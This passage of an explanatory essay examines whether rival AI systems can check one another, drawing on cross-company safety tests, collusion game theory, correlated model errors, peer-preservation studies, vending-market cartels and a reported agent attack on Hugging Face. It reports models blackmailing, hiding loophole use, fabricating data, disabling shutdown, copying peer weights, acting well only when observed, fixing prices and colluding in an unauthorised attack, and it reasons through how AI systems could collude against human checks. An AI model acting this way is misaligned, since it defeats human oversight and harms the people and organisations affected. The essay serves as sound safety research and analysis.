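3. The systems have opposed tasks. A proposer tries to produce a good plan, while a critic tries to find what is wrong with it.
4. No system remembers earlier tasks. A critic can't return a favour that a proposer did for it last week.
5. Each system gets only the information its task requires. A critic might see the software but not who wrote the repair or who else is checking it.

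In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he adds a sixth measure, which is to let the systems communicate only through a few channels the designers have chosen.

The flaw stays hidden only if every critic stays silent. If each of 20 critics has a one in ten chance of exposing it, independently of the others, at least one will do so about 88 per cent of the time. But if each critic also objects wrongly to 5 per cent of sound plans, again independently, about 64 per cent of sound plans will draw at least one objection. People can't reject every plan that draws an objection, so they still need a way to judge which objections are right. And if the critics are all versions of one model, they may all miss the same flaw, however many there are.

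A critic in this scheme receives a plan and returns a list of faults, much as a translation program returns a translation. It doesn't need to want to resist anyone. But it examines only what people give it, so it would miss an AI system that secretly copied itself to another server. Someone must therefore assign other systems to look for hidden copies. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* includes a role of this kind, in which specialised systems monitor how other systems carry out a plan and report to humans, who can then change the plan.

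### What the measures cost

Drexler thinks that developers have good practical reasons to adopt these measures anyway, for example because competing proposals improve the answers and critics catch ordinary mistakes. This is plausible for proposals and critics but less so for limits on memory. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers are building models that carry out multi-step tasks and retain context across longer conversations. A customer who has spent a week explaining a project to an assistant will not want it to forget what it was told.

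One sympathetic critic of the proposal finds its costs acceptable but doubts that a typical software developer would take them on. People neglect good computer security in the same way, even though it is often worth the money, unless someone makes them think about the risks. Concern about collusion would probably have to be widespread before many developers adopted the measures. The critic gives a 50 per cent chance that the measures would give people enough time to create something more stable with the help of very capable AI advice. This estimate is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, but it shows that even a sympathetic critic regards the measures as temporary.

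Another drawback is that critics must understand deception to find it. Some opponents of having AI systems check each other would prefer a single system that works on one engineering problem and knows nothing about minds, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to reason about minds. Such an alarm wouldn't work for a critic, because its job is to reason about how other systems might deceive people. If a critic ever stopped being a bounded tool, it would already know how to deceive its overseers.

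### Leaving the rivalry to companies

A scheme of checks could also rely on the ambition of human organisations, with AI systems as their tools. Companies already want to outdo each other, so nobody has to train that desire into the AI systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the safety filters normally placed around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

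Much of Anthropic's checking relied on an auditing agent, a version of Claude that invented situations and played the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the results, and researchers reviewed them. Anthropic's staff decided what to look for.

| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help, for example with bombs or planning attacks |
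| Anthropic | Sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) | Every model from both companies except o3 had some trouble with it |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in an invented scenario | o3 blackmailed someone in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent |
| Anthropic | Sabotage under the eye of a monitor | Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, largely because they coped better with the test's tools |
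| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models had perfect scores, as did o3 |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) | Claude models resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time |
| OpenAI | Scheming (forbidden actions and lies about them) | o3 and Sonnet 4 did it least |

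Both companies reported strengths in their competitor's models. Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, and found no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

One of OpenAI's 13 scheming tests gave the model a fixed quota of computing power too small for its task, but a loophole let it assign more to a helper. When someone confronted Anthropic's Opus 4 after it had used the loophole, its private reasoning included a plan to stress technical details and avoid admitting what it had done. A competitor's test can therefore reveal the kind of behaviour that would defeat a resource ceiling.

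The results are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic's testing software suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using it in about 6 per cent of conversations. OpenAI had designed most of its scheming tests to catch its own smaller models. In some runs, models also concluded that they were being tested, which may have changed how they behaved.

### How far companies will check each other

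A company gains customers if people learn that its competitor's product is unsafe, so it has a reason to look for problems. But in this exercise each company needed the other's consent to look, and that consent could easily be withdrawn. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month the results appeared, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Madison gave each branch of government powers it could use against another branch's wishes, and neither company had anything comparable.

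The tests were also slow compared with the pace of development. Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July, and by the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which the exercise didn't cover. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models. A check that takes two months is too slow to stop an attack in progress, though it can expose recurring bad behavior in a model.

Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising. They thought that publishing test materials might scale better. A year later, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data. The companies had not presented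 it as a finished deal. A binding contract would make it harder for either company to withdraw access during a dispute, but it would still not cover unreleased models.

Outside inspectors could see more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit "embedded evaluators", who would have about as much access as an employee and could watch a model's training. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they inspect. Virginia's judges had the same problem when they depended on the legislature for their pay.

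Even with better access, the AI systems might not remain instruments. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes an OpenAI agent that found an exposed access key, tried to use it to retrieve historical data, and made the data up when this failed. Another agent put files on the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. If a company's auditing agent invented evidence in these ways, the company might use it to accuse its competitor. Each company therefore needs people, or at least unrelated software, to confirm what its own AI systems report.

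### Checking by refusal

AI systems might also protect people by refusing to help anyone seize power. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It points out that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that seizing power becomes difficult when enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do these people's work would remove that obstacle. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

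An AI system can refuse a request without wanting power, since it gains nothing by refusing. The request itself prompts the refusal, so nobody has to start the resistance. Refusal is also immediate, which matters if humans are slow to react.

However, AI systems may all refuse or all obey together. If 1,000 soldiers each have a one in ten chance of refusing an order, independently, about 100 will refuse. If 1,000 copies of one model do the soldiers' work, and the model has a one in ten chance of refusing, there is a nine in ten chance that every copy obeys. Using models from several developers would restore some of the variety, provided that the organiser of the coup couldn't choose the most obedient model or retrain one.

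OpenAI's jailbreak tests suggest that this variety is real. In one test, users tried to get seven models acting as maths tutors to give away answers they had been told to withhold. Sonnet 4 resisted users who appealed to an outside authority, such as a programme director, but was more likely to believe that its rules had changed during the conversation. o3 showed the opposite pattern. A coup organiser who needed both models would have to deceive each in a different way. But the most successful message, in which the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, fooled six of the seven. An organiser who already holds office could make much more convincing claims to authority.

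A system must also understand what it is taking part in. An AI system told to reset 200 passwords may not know that they belong to members of parliament, whereas a soldier outside parliament can see the building. Drexler's fifth measure, giving each system only the information its task requires, makes a system even less likely to recognise a coup. A designer who wanted both protections could leave most systems ignorant of the wider plan and give a few separate critics enough information to judge the whole plan.

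Refusal is much less useful against an AI system that acts alone, because if B can copy itself without A's help, A has nothing to refuse. Anthropic's constitution partly covers this case by asking Claude to report dangerous behaviour by other AI systems to the people it works for. But those people may be the ones organising the coup, and for now Anthropic doesn't want Claude to alert outsiders without permission.

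Anthropic's tests show why the company is cautious. In one invented scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought. It found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums, and redirected the water. When the board was about to undo this by resetting the system, GPT-4.1 emailed journalists. Its resistance apparently came from concern for the people without water, so a system can start to resist without being ambitious. But the auditing agent had told it to act autonomously and had left a list of press contacts for it to find. Bowman and colleagues worried that a model might do the same because of poor judgement or misleading evidence. Anyone able to fake such evidence could get the model to act against an innocent organisation.

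A compromise would be to send a record of every refusal to people whom the organiser doesn't control, such as a court or a legislative committee. The AI system would only have to refuse, and humans would decide whether to investigate. They would have to decide before the organiser found a more obedient system.

### Whether people can keep up and customers will wait

Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people have time to choose among them. He accepts that AI systems will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles, but people can plan for these in advance. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy allows for a very fast counterstrike.

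This reply works when people can foresee the danger. They could decide beforehand that a monitor may cut off any system that copies itself, and the monitor could then act within seconds. They would have to accept that it would sometimes cut off a harmless system. If nobody had imagined an attack, the monitor would still have to wait for a human decision or refer the attack to an AI system with wider authority.

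Ordinary work puts steadier pressure on human control. If an AI system makes 200 proposals a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes more than 33 hours, or the full working day of at least four people. A competitor that lets its AI system act without approval saves those wages. Drexler suggests using AI to predict which proposals people would object to, so that they check only those. If people had to check only one proposal in 20, the work would take under two hours, but they would then depend on the system that chose which proposals to show them.

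Competition can also distort the advice of systems that only advise. Suppose an honest plan is worth 10 if people adopt it, which they do half the time, and an exaggerated plan is worth 8 if people adopt it, which they do 90 per cent of the time. If developers reward an adviser for actual results, its average reward is 5 for the honest plan and 7.2 for the exaggerated one. Drexler would instead score each plan on how well it would work if people adopted it, which favours the honest plan by 10 to 8. But he warns that if developers compete for customers, the most appealing advice may win even when it is harmful.

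The market already seems to favour autonomy. Mint reports that OpenAI has increasingly automated its experimental training, and that its agents sometimes message employees about bugs without being explicitly told to. Bounded tools will probably not replace such agents unless laws, insurers or large customers require it.

The systems that check the agents can still be bounded, because many checking tasks are short, as Carlsmith observed. But a bounded monitor has no drive to defend itself, and the agent may try to disable it. Kumari reports that OpenAI has tested its monitors against simulated and recorded incidents that include such attempts. People must protect the monitor by running it on machines the agent can't reach, and they need a second alarm that sounds if the monitor stops reporting.

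## Keeping the rivals from making a deal with each other

A monitor that people have protected from attack could still side with the system it watches if that system offers it more than they do. The most that system could offer is a share of what the two would gain by excluding humans from power.

Suppose that A earns 5 for exposing B, but that the two would gain 20 between them if A kept quiet and they went on to exclude humans. If A is sure that B will split the gain equally, it expects 10, so it keeps quiet and the check fails. But B might break its promise and leave A with nothing. If k is the probability that B keeps its promise, A's expected gain from silence is 10k, so A keeps quiet only if k is above one half. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

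Raising the reward for exposing B has a limited effect because B can raise its offer to A. A reward of 12 beats the 10 that A would get from an equal split, but B can then offer 13 and keep 7, which is still better for B than being exposed. If A is certain that B will pay, humans must offer the whole 20 to be sure of outbidding B. If the 20 stands for everything humans own, paying it means giving up what they wanted to protect.

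Making silence risky takes fewer resources. Suppose that k is 80 per cent, so silence is worth 8 to A. If humans have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the silence, in which case A gets no share and loses 10, the expected value of silence falls to 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, and A reports.

A and B can both gain from a deal even if their goals are different. Two systems that want to use the world for entirely different purposes might each rather have an even chance of controlling it than be switched off. The gain disappears only if their goals are exact opposites, and nobody can yet specify an AI system's goals precisely enough to arrange that.

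### Why one AI system might trust another

Courts make human promises more reliable, but no human court would enforce an agreement between AI systems to exclude humans. System A would need some other reason to expect System B to keep its promise.

A might be able to predict whether B will keep a promise by reading B's code, as one program can sometimes do with another. However, today's large models consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of intentions, and B could show A one program while running another. Better tools would make the models easier to read, but an AI that checks its rival needs to see inside it to catch misbehavior, and the same access might let it verify the rival's promises.

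A might also predict B because the two reason alike. Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that systems should reason in increasingly similar ways as they get better at it, because there is only one reality to be right about. Each could then predict the others by examining its own thinking. If it found that it would join a conspiracy and share the gains honestly, it could conclude without sending any message that the others would too. Ruthenis compares such systems to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when questioned separately. Humans would be in the position of a third criminal, whom the two know less well and who looks like the liar because his story is different.

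Such reasoning could hold together a conspiracy that ordinary self-interest would break. Suppose A and B watch each other. They get 10 each if both keep quiet and 5 each if both report. If only one reports, it gets 12 and the other gets nothing. Whatever B does, A gets more by reporting. But suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability s. A then expects 10s from silence and 5s + 12(1 − s) from reporting, so silence is better if s is above 12/17, or about 71 per cent.

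Some decision theorists would object that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A shouldn't choose as if it controlled B. The claim that good reasoners become nearly identical is also doubtful, since two excellent forecasters can agree about the weather and still differ in how they treat someone who trusts them.

Finally, A and B could build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs, and give it everything they have. If A had 60 per cent of their combined strength, its goals might get 60 per cent of the weight. Neither would have to trust the other once the successor was running. Ruthenis admits that each would be tempted to rig the construction in its own favour, but expects AI systems to manage at least as well as countries that make treaties. Humans couldn't join because they don't know how to specify their own values exactly, or how to check whether the successor had them.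 If they knew how to do both, they could build an aligned system and wouldn't need the rivals.

### Points 34 and 35

Yudkowsky (2022) makes a brief case against rival AI systems in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argues in point 34 that humans can't take part in agreements between superintelligences because humans can't reason reliably about the superintelligences' code. If 20 superintelligences with different goals share the world with humanity, he expects them to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

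Point 35 is about schemes in which one AI system checks another. In his example, a system that secretly wants to make staples designs microscopic machinery, and a system that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, k is 1, and no reward humans could offer comes close to half the universe.

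Yudkowsky says the need to verify the commitment excludes systems of human-level intelligence. His two points are predictions about what superintelligences will be able to do, and he doesn't prove them. But they show why a scheme that works among today's systems could stop working after an upgrade, even if the systems' goals and rewards stayed the same.

### The tribe between two industrial nations

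Ruthenis finds these arguments plausible but unnecessary. Ruthenis's simpler argument is that powerful parties often exploit weaker ones together, even when they hate each other, because they can negotiate faster and more precisely with each other than with the weak.

The essay illustrates this with a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two rival industrial nations. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. The tribesman knows where the resources are, so he offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and his chosen ally considers it seriously.

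But the two nations meet much more often than either meets him. In one meeting, his ally hints that the tribe dislikes the other nation, to win a small diplomatic point. The other nation becomes suspicious, which makes a trap harder to set and his offer less valuable. After a few more meetings, both nations know what he is planning. The other nation makes a counter-offer, perhaps a concession in a trade treaty he has never heard of, and the two divide the land between them, though neither planned this at the start.

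Ruthenis imagines that the nations can convey in two seconds what takes the tribesman ten minutes. At that rate, they can complete 300 exchanges while he completes one, and each exchange gives them another chance to improve their terms at his expense.

This argument doesn't require superintelligence, so it could apply sooner than Yudkowsky's. However, fast communication only helps two parties find a deal, and they can still break it. One commenter objected that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that some tribes did better than others partly because of the allies they chose.

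Humans could try to narrow the gap by restricting the channels between the systems, as Drexler recommends. They could also have an AI adviser negotiate for them at the systems' speed, but then they would have to make sure nobody could bribe it.

### What could spoil the deal

The weaker partner in a conspiracy has good reason to fear that the conspiracy will succeed. While humans can still switch B off, A can threaten to report it, but A loses this threat when humans lose their power. If B is stronger, it may then have no reason to keep its promise to A. A would therefore need to verify that B will keep its promise, build a joint successor with B, or stay strong enough to punish a betrayal. If it can do none of these, k may well be below one half, and A is better off with the humans' reward.

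Conspiracies also get harder to maintain as they grow, because any one member can expose the rest. Bribes cost more when there are more checkers. If four checking AIs can each earn 5 by reporting B, B would have to pay them more than 20 in total to keep them quiet, which is more than the conspiracy gains. If humans paid only the first system to report, a system that expected another to report would have a reason to do so sooner.

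Having more rivals helps much less if the systems make similar decisions, as copies of one model may. It may also increase the gains from excluding humans, which would make the bribes easier to provide.

A scheme might work for some years among AI systems near the human-level limit that Yudkowsky mentions. People evolved to read one another's intentions, but developers may have little reason to train AI systems for the same skill. The scheme would do lasting good only if people used those years to prepare for stronger systems, and nobody knows how many years there would be.

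The same commenter also doubted that every coalition would exclude humans, expecting systems with some concern for humans to ally with one another and the rest to form a counter-coalition. This reply departs from Ruthenis's assumption that none of the systems cares about humans for their own sake.

### Christiano's cookie thieves

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended using several systems with different objectives in *On heterogeneous objectives*. He was answering Yudkowsky's warning that people who can't reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't think they can do it with two.

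Christiano pointed out that developers already combine parts with different objectives. A self-driving car has separate parts for vision, route planning and control, and nobody has defined "driving well" precisely enough to train them all on it. In a generative adversarial network, one part produces imitations of real data and another is trained to distinguish the imitations from the real data. If both became perfect at their tasks, the imitations would follow the same distribution as the real data. Opposed objectives can therefore produce a result that is neither part's objective.

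He took collusion seriously, though, and illustrated it with two agents that can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1, but if the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other agent earns 1. If both can commit to interfering only when the other does, both steal and neither interferes, even though each would gain by stopping the other's theft.

Banning such commitments doesn't solve the problem if the agents meet every day. Suppose each tolerates the other's thefts until the other interferes, after which all stealing stops. An agent that steals and interferes on the same day gets 2 once and then nothing. An agent that keeps to the arrangement gets 1 a day for as long as it lasts. If q is the chance of another day, the arrangement is worth 1/(1 − q) on average, which is more than 2 if q is above one half. Even agents that meet only once might cooperate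 if they can predict each other well enough.

Christiano was nevertheless "not (yet) concerned", because of the way developers train models. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, makes small changes to a model to improve its score on the current cases. Under certain mathematical conditions, the model's average score will eventually be nearly as good as that of any fixed alternative on the same cases. A model that let thefts pass in return for possible favours later would score worse than one that stopped them, so training would push the model towards stopping them.

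The guarantee assumes a simple (convex) optimisation problem, and training a large neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano also assumed that training rewards single actions and that long-term aims enter only through human judgements of those actions. He thought very long training might produce parts of a model that distort that training to preserve themselves, and that some reinforcement learning methods needed separate study. He concluded that people should keep considering designs with conflicting objectives and worrying about collusion.

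His reassurance is much weaker for rivals like Brin's, which plan years ahead to gain computing power. That is the kind of system that would tolerate a theft now in exchange for a larger share later, whereas a critic trained to find faults in one document at a time gains nothing by doing a favour.

### What makes rivals independent

Systems that never make a deal can still fail together if they have the same weaknesses. Different developers, training data and architectures (the basic designs of the models) should make this less likely, and different owners should make it harder for one person to command all the systems.

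These kinds of independence can fail separately. Two developers may train their models on mostly the same internet text, or one may train its model on the other's answers. Two companies may share an investor or rent computers from the same supplier. If A and B run in one company's data centres, whoever controls them can switch off either system, however differently the two think. Testing the models' answers wouldn't reveal this, so a designer has to examine contracts and ownership as well.

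The developer's name isn't a reliable guide to which models are alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

### How alike different models' errors are

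Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. Among 71 of them, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Sharing a developer raised agreement there by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

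*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found this trend as models became more capable. The researchers had nine models grade other models' answers, and every grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A checking AI might therefore be lenient towards a rival that thinks like it, even without a deal between them.

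Newer models haven't escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their errors. An error correlation of 0 means that the models err independently, and 1 means that they always err on the same items. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

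independent judges. The table shows the results for 400 pairs of responses. The ten open-weight judges are five models, each with two different prompts.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Google's Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
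| Six leading models and five open-weight ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Three leading models from three companies were therefore worth less than one and a half independent judges. By the same formula, any number of judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be worth fewer than two. Hossain and colleagues didn't identify the cause. The difficulty of the questions, measured by how often the open-weight models failed them, didn't explain the result. Shared training text is a plausible cause.

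Other tasks show similar patterns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The size of such correlations can depend on the grading method. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), results from six laboratories were positively correlated under two grading methods, but more strongly under one than the other.

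The evidence is more encouraging for schemes of checks that need only one system to notice a problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Fifteen checkers could therefore be much more useful to a human judge who can recognise the one correct accusation than to one who counts votes.

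How often all the checkers fail together depends on the task. A panel of four models in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) was unanimously wrong on six of 198 science questions, and two of those six were grading mistakes. In *ClinEdge* (2026), all seven systems failed the same 11 of 32 unusual medical cases. A hostile AI system would benefit from finding the weaknesses its checkers share, so ordinary tests may understate how often they would fail together.

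None of these experiments measured willingness to conspire. Two models can make the same mistakes in chemistry and still have different goals. Similar errors are direct evidence that several checkers may miss the same problem, but only weak evidence that they could predict each other well enough to cooperate without communicating.

A designer can at least choose checkers by how they behave instead of by who made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They compressed each pair of models' answers together to measure how much the patterns overlapped, then tested the models on ten sets of unrelated questions. The pairs whose answers differed most by this measure had 48 per cent less shared failure beyond chance than the pairs whose answers differed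 least. They didn't test whether choosing such pairs improves a group's performance, or whether the result holds for agents that use tools.

Mixing strong and weak models may also help. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a leading model and an open-weight one had an average error correlation of only 0.07. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found the largest improvement from pairing larger models with a smaller auditor that made different errors, and no benefit from taking an auditor from another model family. A weaker model could notice something that the leading models all miss, but it would probably lose a contest with them, so humans would have to be able to act on its report.

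## Testing whether AI systems check one another

Two models that make different mistakes may still cover for each other, so a designer also needs to know what an AI system does when it catches a rival misbehaving. A fair test of this has four requirements:

1. Separate developers must have made the models. Copies of one model may cooperate simply because they are alike.
2. A model must earn something by exposing a rival, and the researchers should first confirm that it works harder when more of that reward is on offer. A promise of 100 points may mean nothing to it.
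3. The models must be able to gain by colluding. If silence pays nothing, a model that reports its rival hasn't resisted any temptation.
4. Some human interest must be at stake, and the researchers must measure what happens to it, because two AI systems can fight each other without helping anyone else.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but people decided what to look for. Other studies have let models decide whether to expose, protect or join one another.

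### Protecting other models from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight leading models routine jobs that would lead to the shutdown of another AI system if the model did them honestly. In one job, the model scored 20 of the other system's answers, which were bad enough to fail, and knew that a low total would end that system's use. In another, the model had to clear files, including the other system's weights, from a server that was about to close.

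Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) quotes Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, as saying that the prompt didn't mention protecting the other system. The models learned about their "peer" from records of how well the two had worked together, which gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models protected the peer in at least some runs, and under some conditions the rate reached 99 per cent. They raised its scores, disabled the shutdown, copied its weights elsewhere, or followed instructions only when they thought humans were watching. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes how the models differed. With a trusted peer, Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown in up to 95 per cent of trials and copied the weights in up to 97 per cent. GPT-5.2 protected its peers less often and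 never copied their weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the job openly, arguing that the shutdown was unethical and that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal undermines a system of checks less than a false score does, because humans find out that they need another checker.

The models earned nothing for their scores, honest or dishonest, so the experiment measured what a checker is inclined to do when no one has offered it a reward or a bribe. Many of these models were inclined to side with the system they were checking. Rivalry might reduce this, since the models protected peers with a poor record of cooperation much less often, though they still protected some of them.

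Having a peer also made models more likely to protect themselves. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the centre where Song's team works, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31 per cent of the time when it had a peer, but rarely when alone. If rivals have the same effect, adding a second system to watch the first could make the first harder to shut down.

### What the replication found

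*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports a replication with five of the eight models. The replication confirmed that models protect peers and that they mostly protect cooperative peers more, but it did not confirm how often they do so. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it reran its own tests on Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, so anyone who relied on a commercial model as a checker would have to keep testing it.

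The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI system. They seem reluctant to get any colleague dismissed. That is less sinister than loyalty to other AI systems, but the human overseer still gets a false report. If this reluctance is the motive, a milder penalty than Brin's outlawry might produce more honest reports.

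Dietrich proposes a different remedy. He works on TRUST, a system in which three models judge political statements from a critical, a balanced and a charitable point of view, and a supervising model combines their verdicts. The supervisor could see which model had written each verdict, and Dietrich wants to remove the names so that it can't favour a peer. He hasn't yet measured whether the supervisor favours any of them. In the replication, models protected humans too, which gives some reason to doubt that hiding names would be enough. Hiding the record of past cooperation might help more, and Drexler's rule against memory would also do that.

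Training may change how models protect their peers. The replication tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1 per cent. But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. Larger models may differ. If they follow the same pattern, a developer who trained a checker not to protect its peers might end up with one that protected them only when it was not being observed.

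### Fixing prices

AI systems can gain by colluding in simulated markets. In Vending-Bench Arena, made by the testing company Andon Labs, several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email, trade with and pay one another, and each tries to finish with as much money as possible. In a July 2026 round, the competitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, the models knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which ones, because they all had human pseudonyms.

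According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

Suppose that 300 customers a week buy from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a $65 profit. If one charges $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192. That incentive can break up a conspiracy, and Sol undercut the others at once. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI systems won't trust each other, but by itself it did almost nothing for customers. In this example, the one-cent cut saves them $3 in total, while competition that brought the price down to $1.60 would have saved them $165.

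TechFeed reports that Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 a balance of $11,182, which matches its average when it ran a machine without competitors. One round is too little to show that betrayal is profitable. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that even the single-model version averages results over five runs.

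The models could also complain to the management, which makes the Arena closer to a fair test than the shutdown experiments. However, they were competing for the highest bank balance, not a reward for exposing a cartel. The customers were also simulated, so no real person lost money.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 also formed a cartel in an earlier round. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it faced Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Some models therefore collude more readily than others, even when they come from the same developer.

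Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The dependence that Madison warned against could develop this way among AI systems that began as equals. A designer who lets rivals trade would need to watch for it.

*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. Every model tested used a message channel to form a cartel, whose members agreed on a minimum price and enforced it. All six traders were AI systems, so the auctions show how readily models collude against other models. It is less clear whether they would collude against people they could identify.

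### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were among tens of thousands whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR based its report on six days that two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI.

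Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer and for clues that might be at Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use access it had no right to. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when an agent called 38148c vetoed this as manipulation. But 38148c was also the name of the agent that found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

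The agents had developed their own rules for vetoes and for pausing work, and they sometimes followed them. In another case, an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Letting the agent that wants to act set the deadline for objections makes a veto a weak check.

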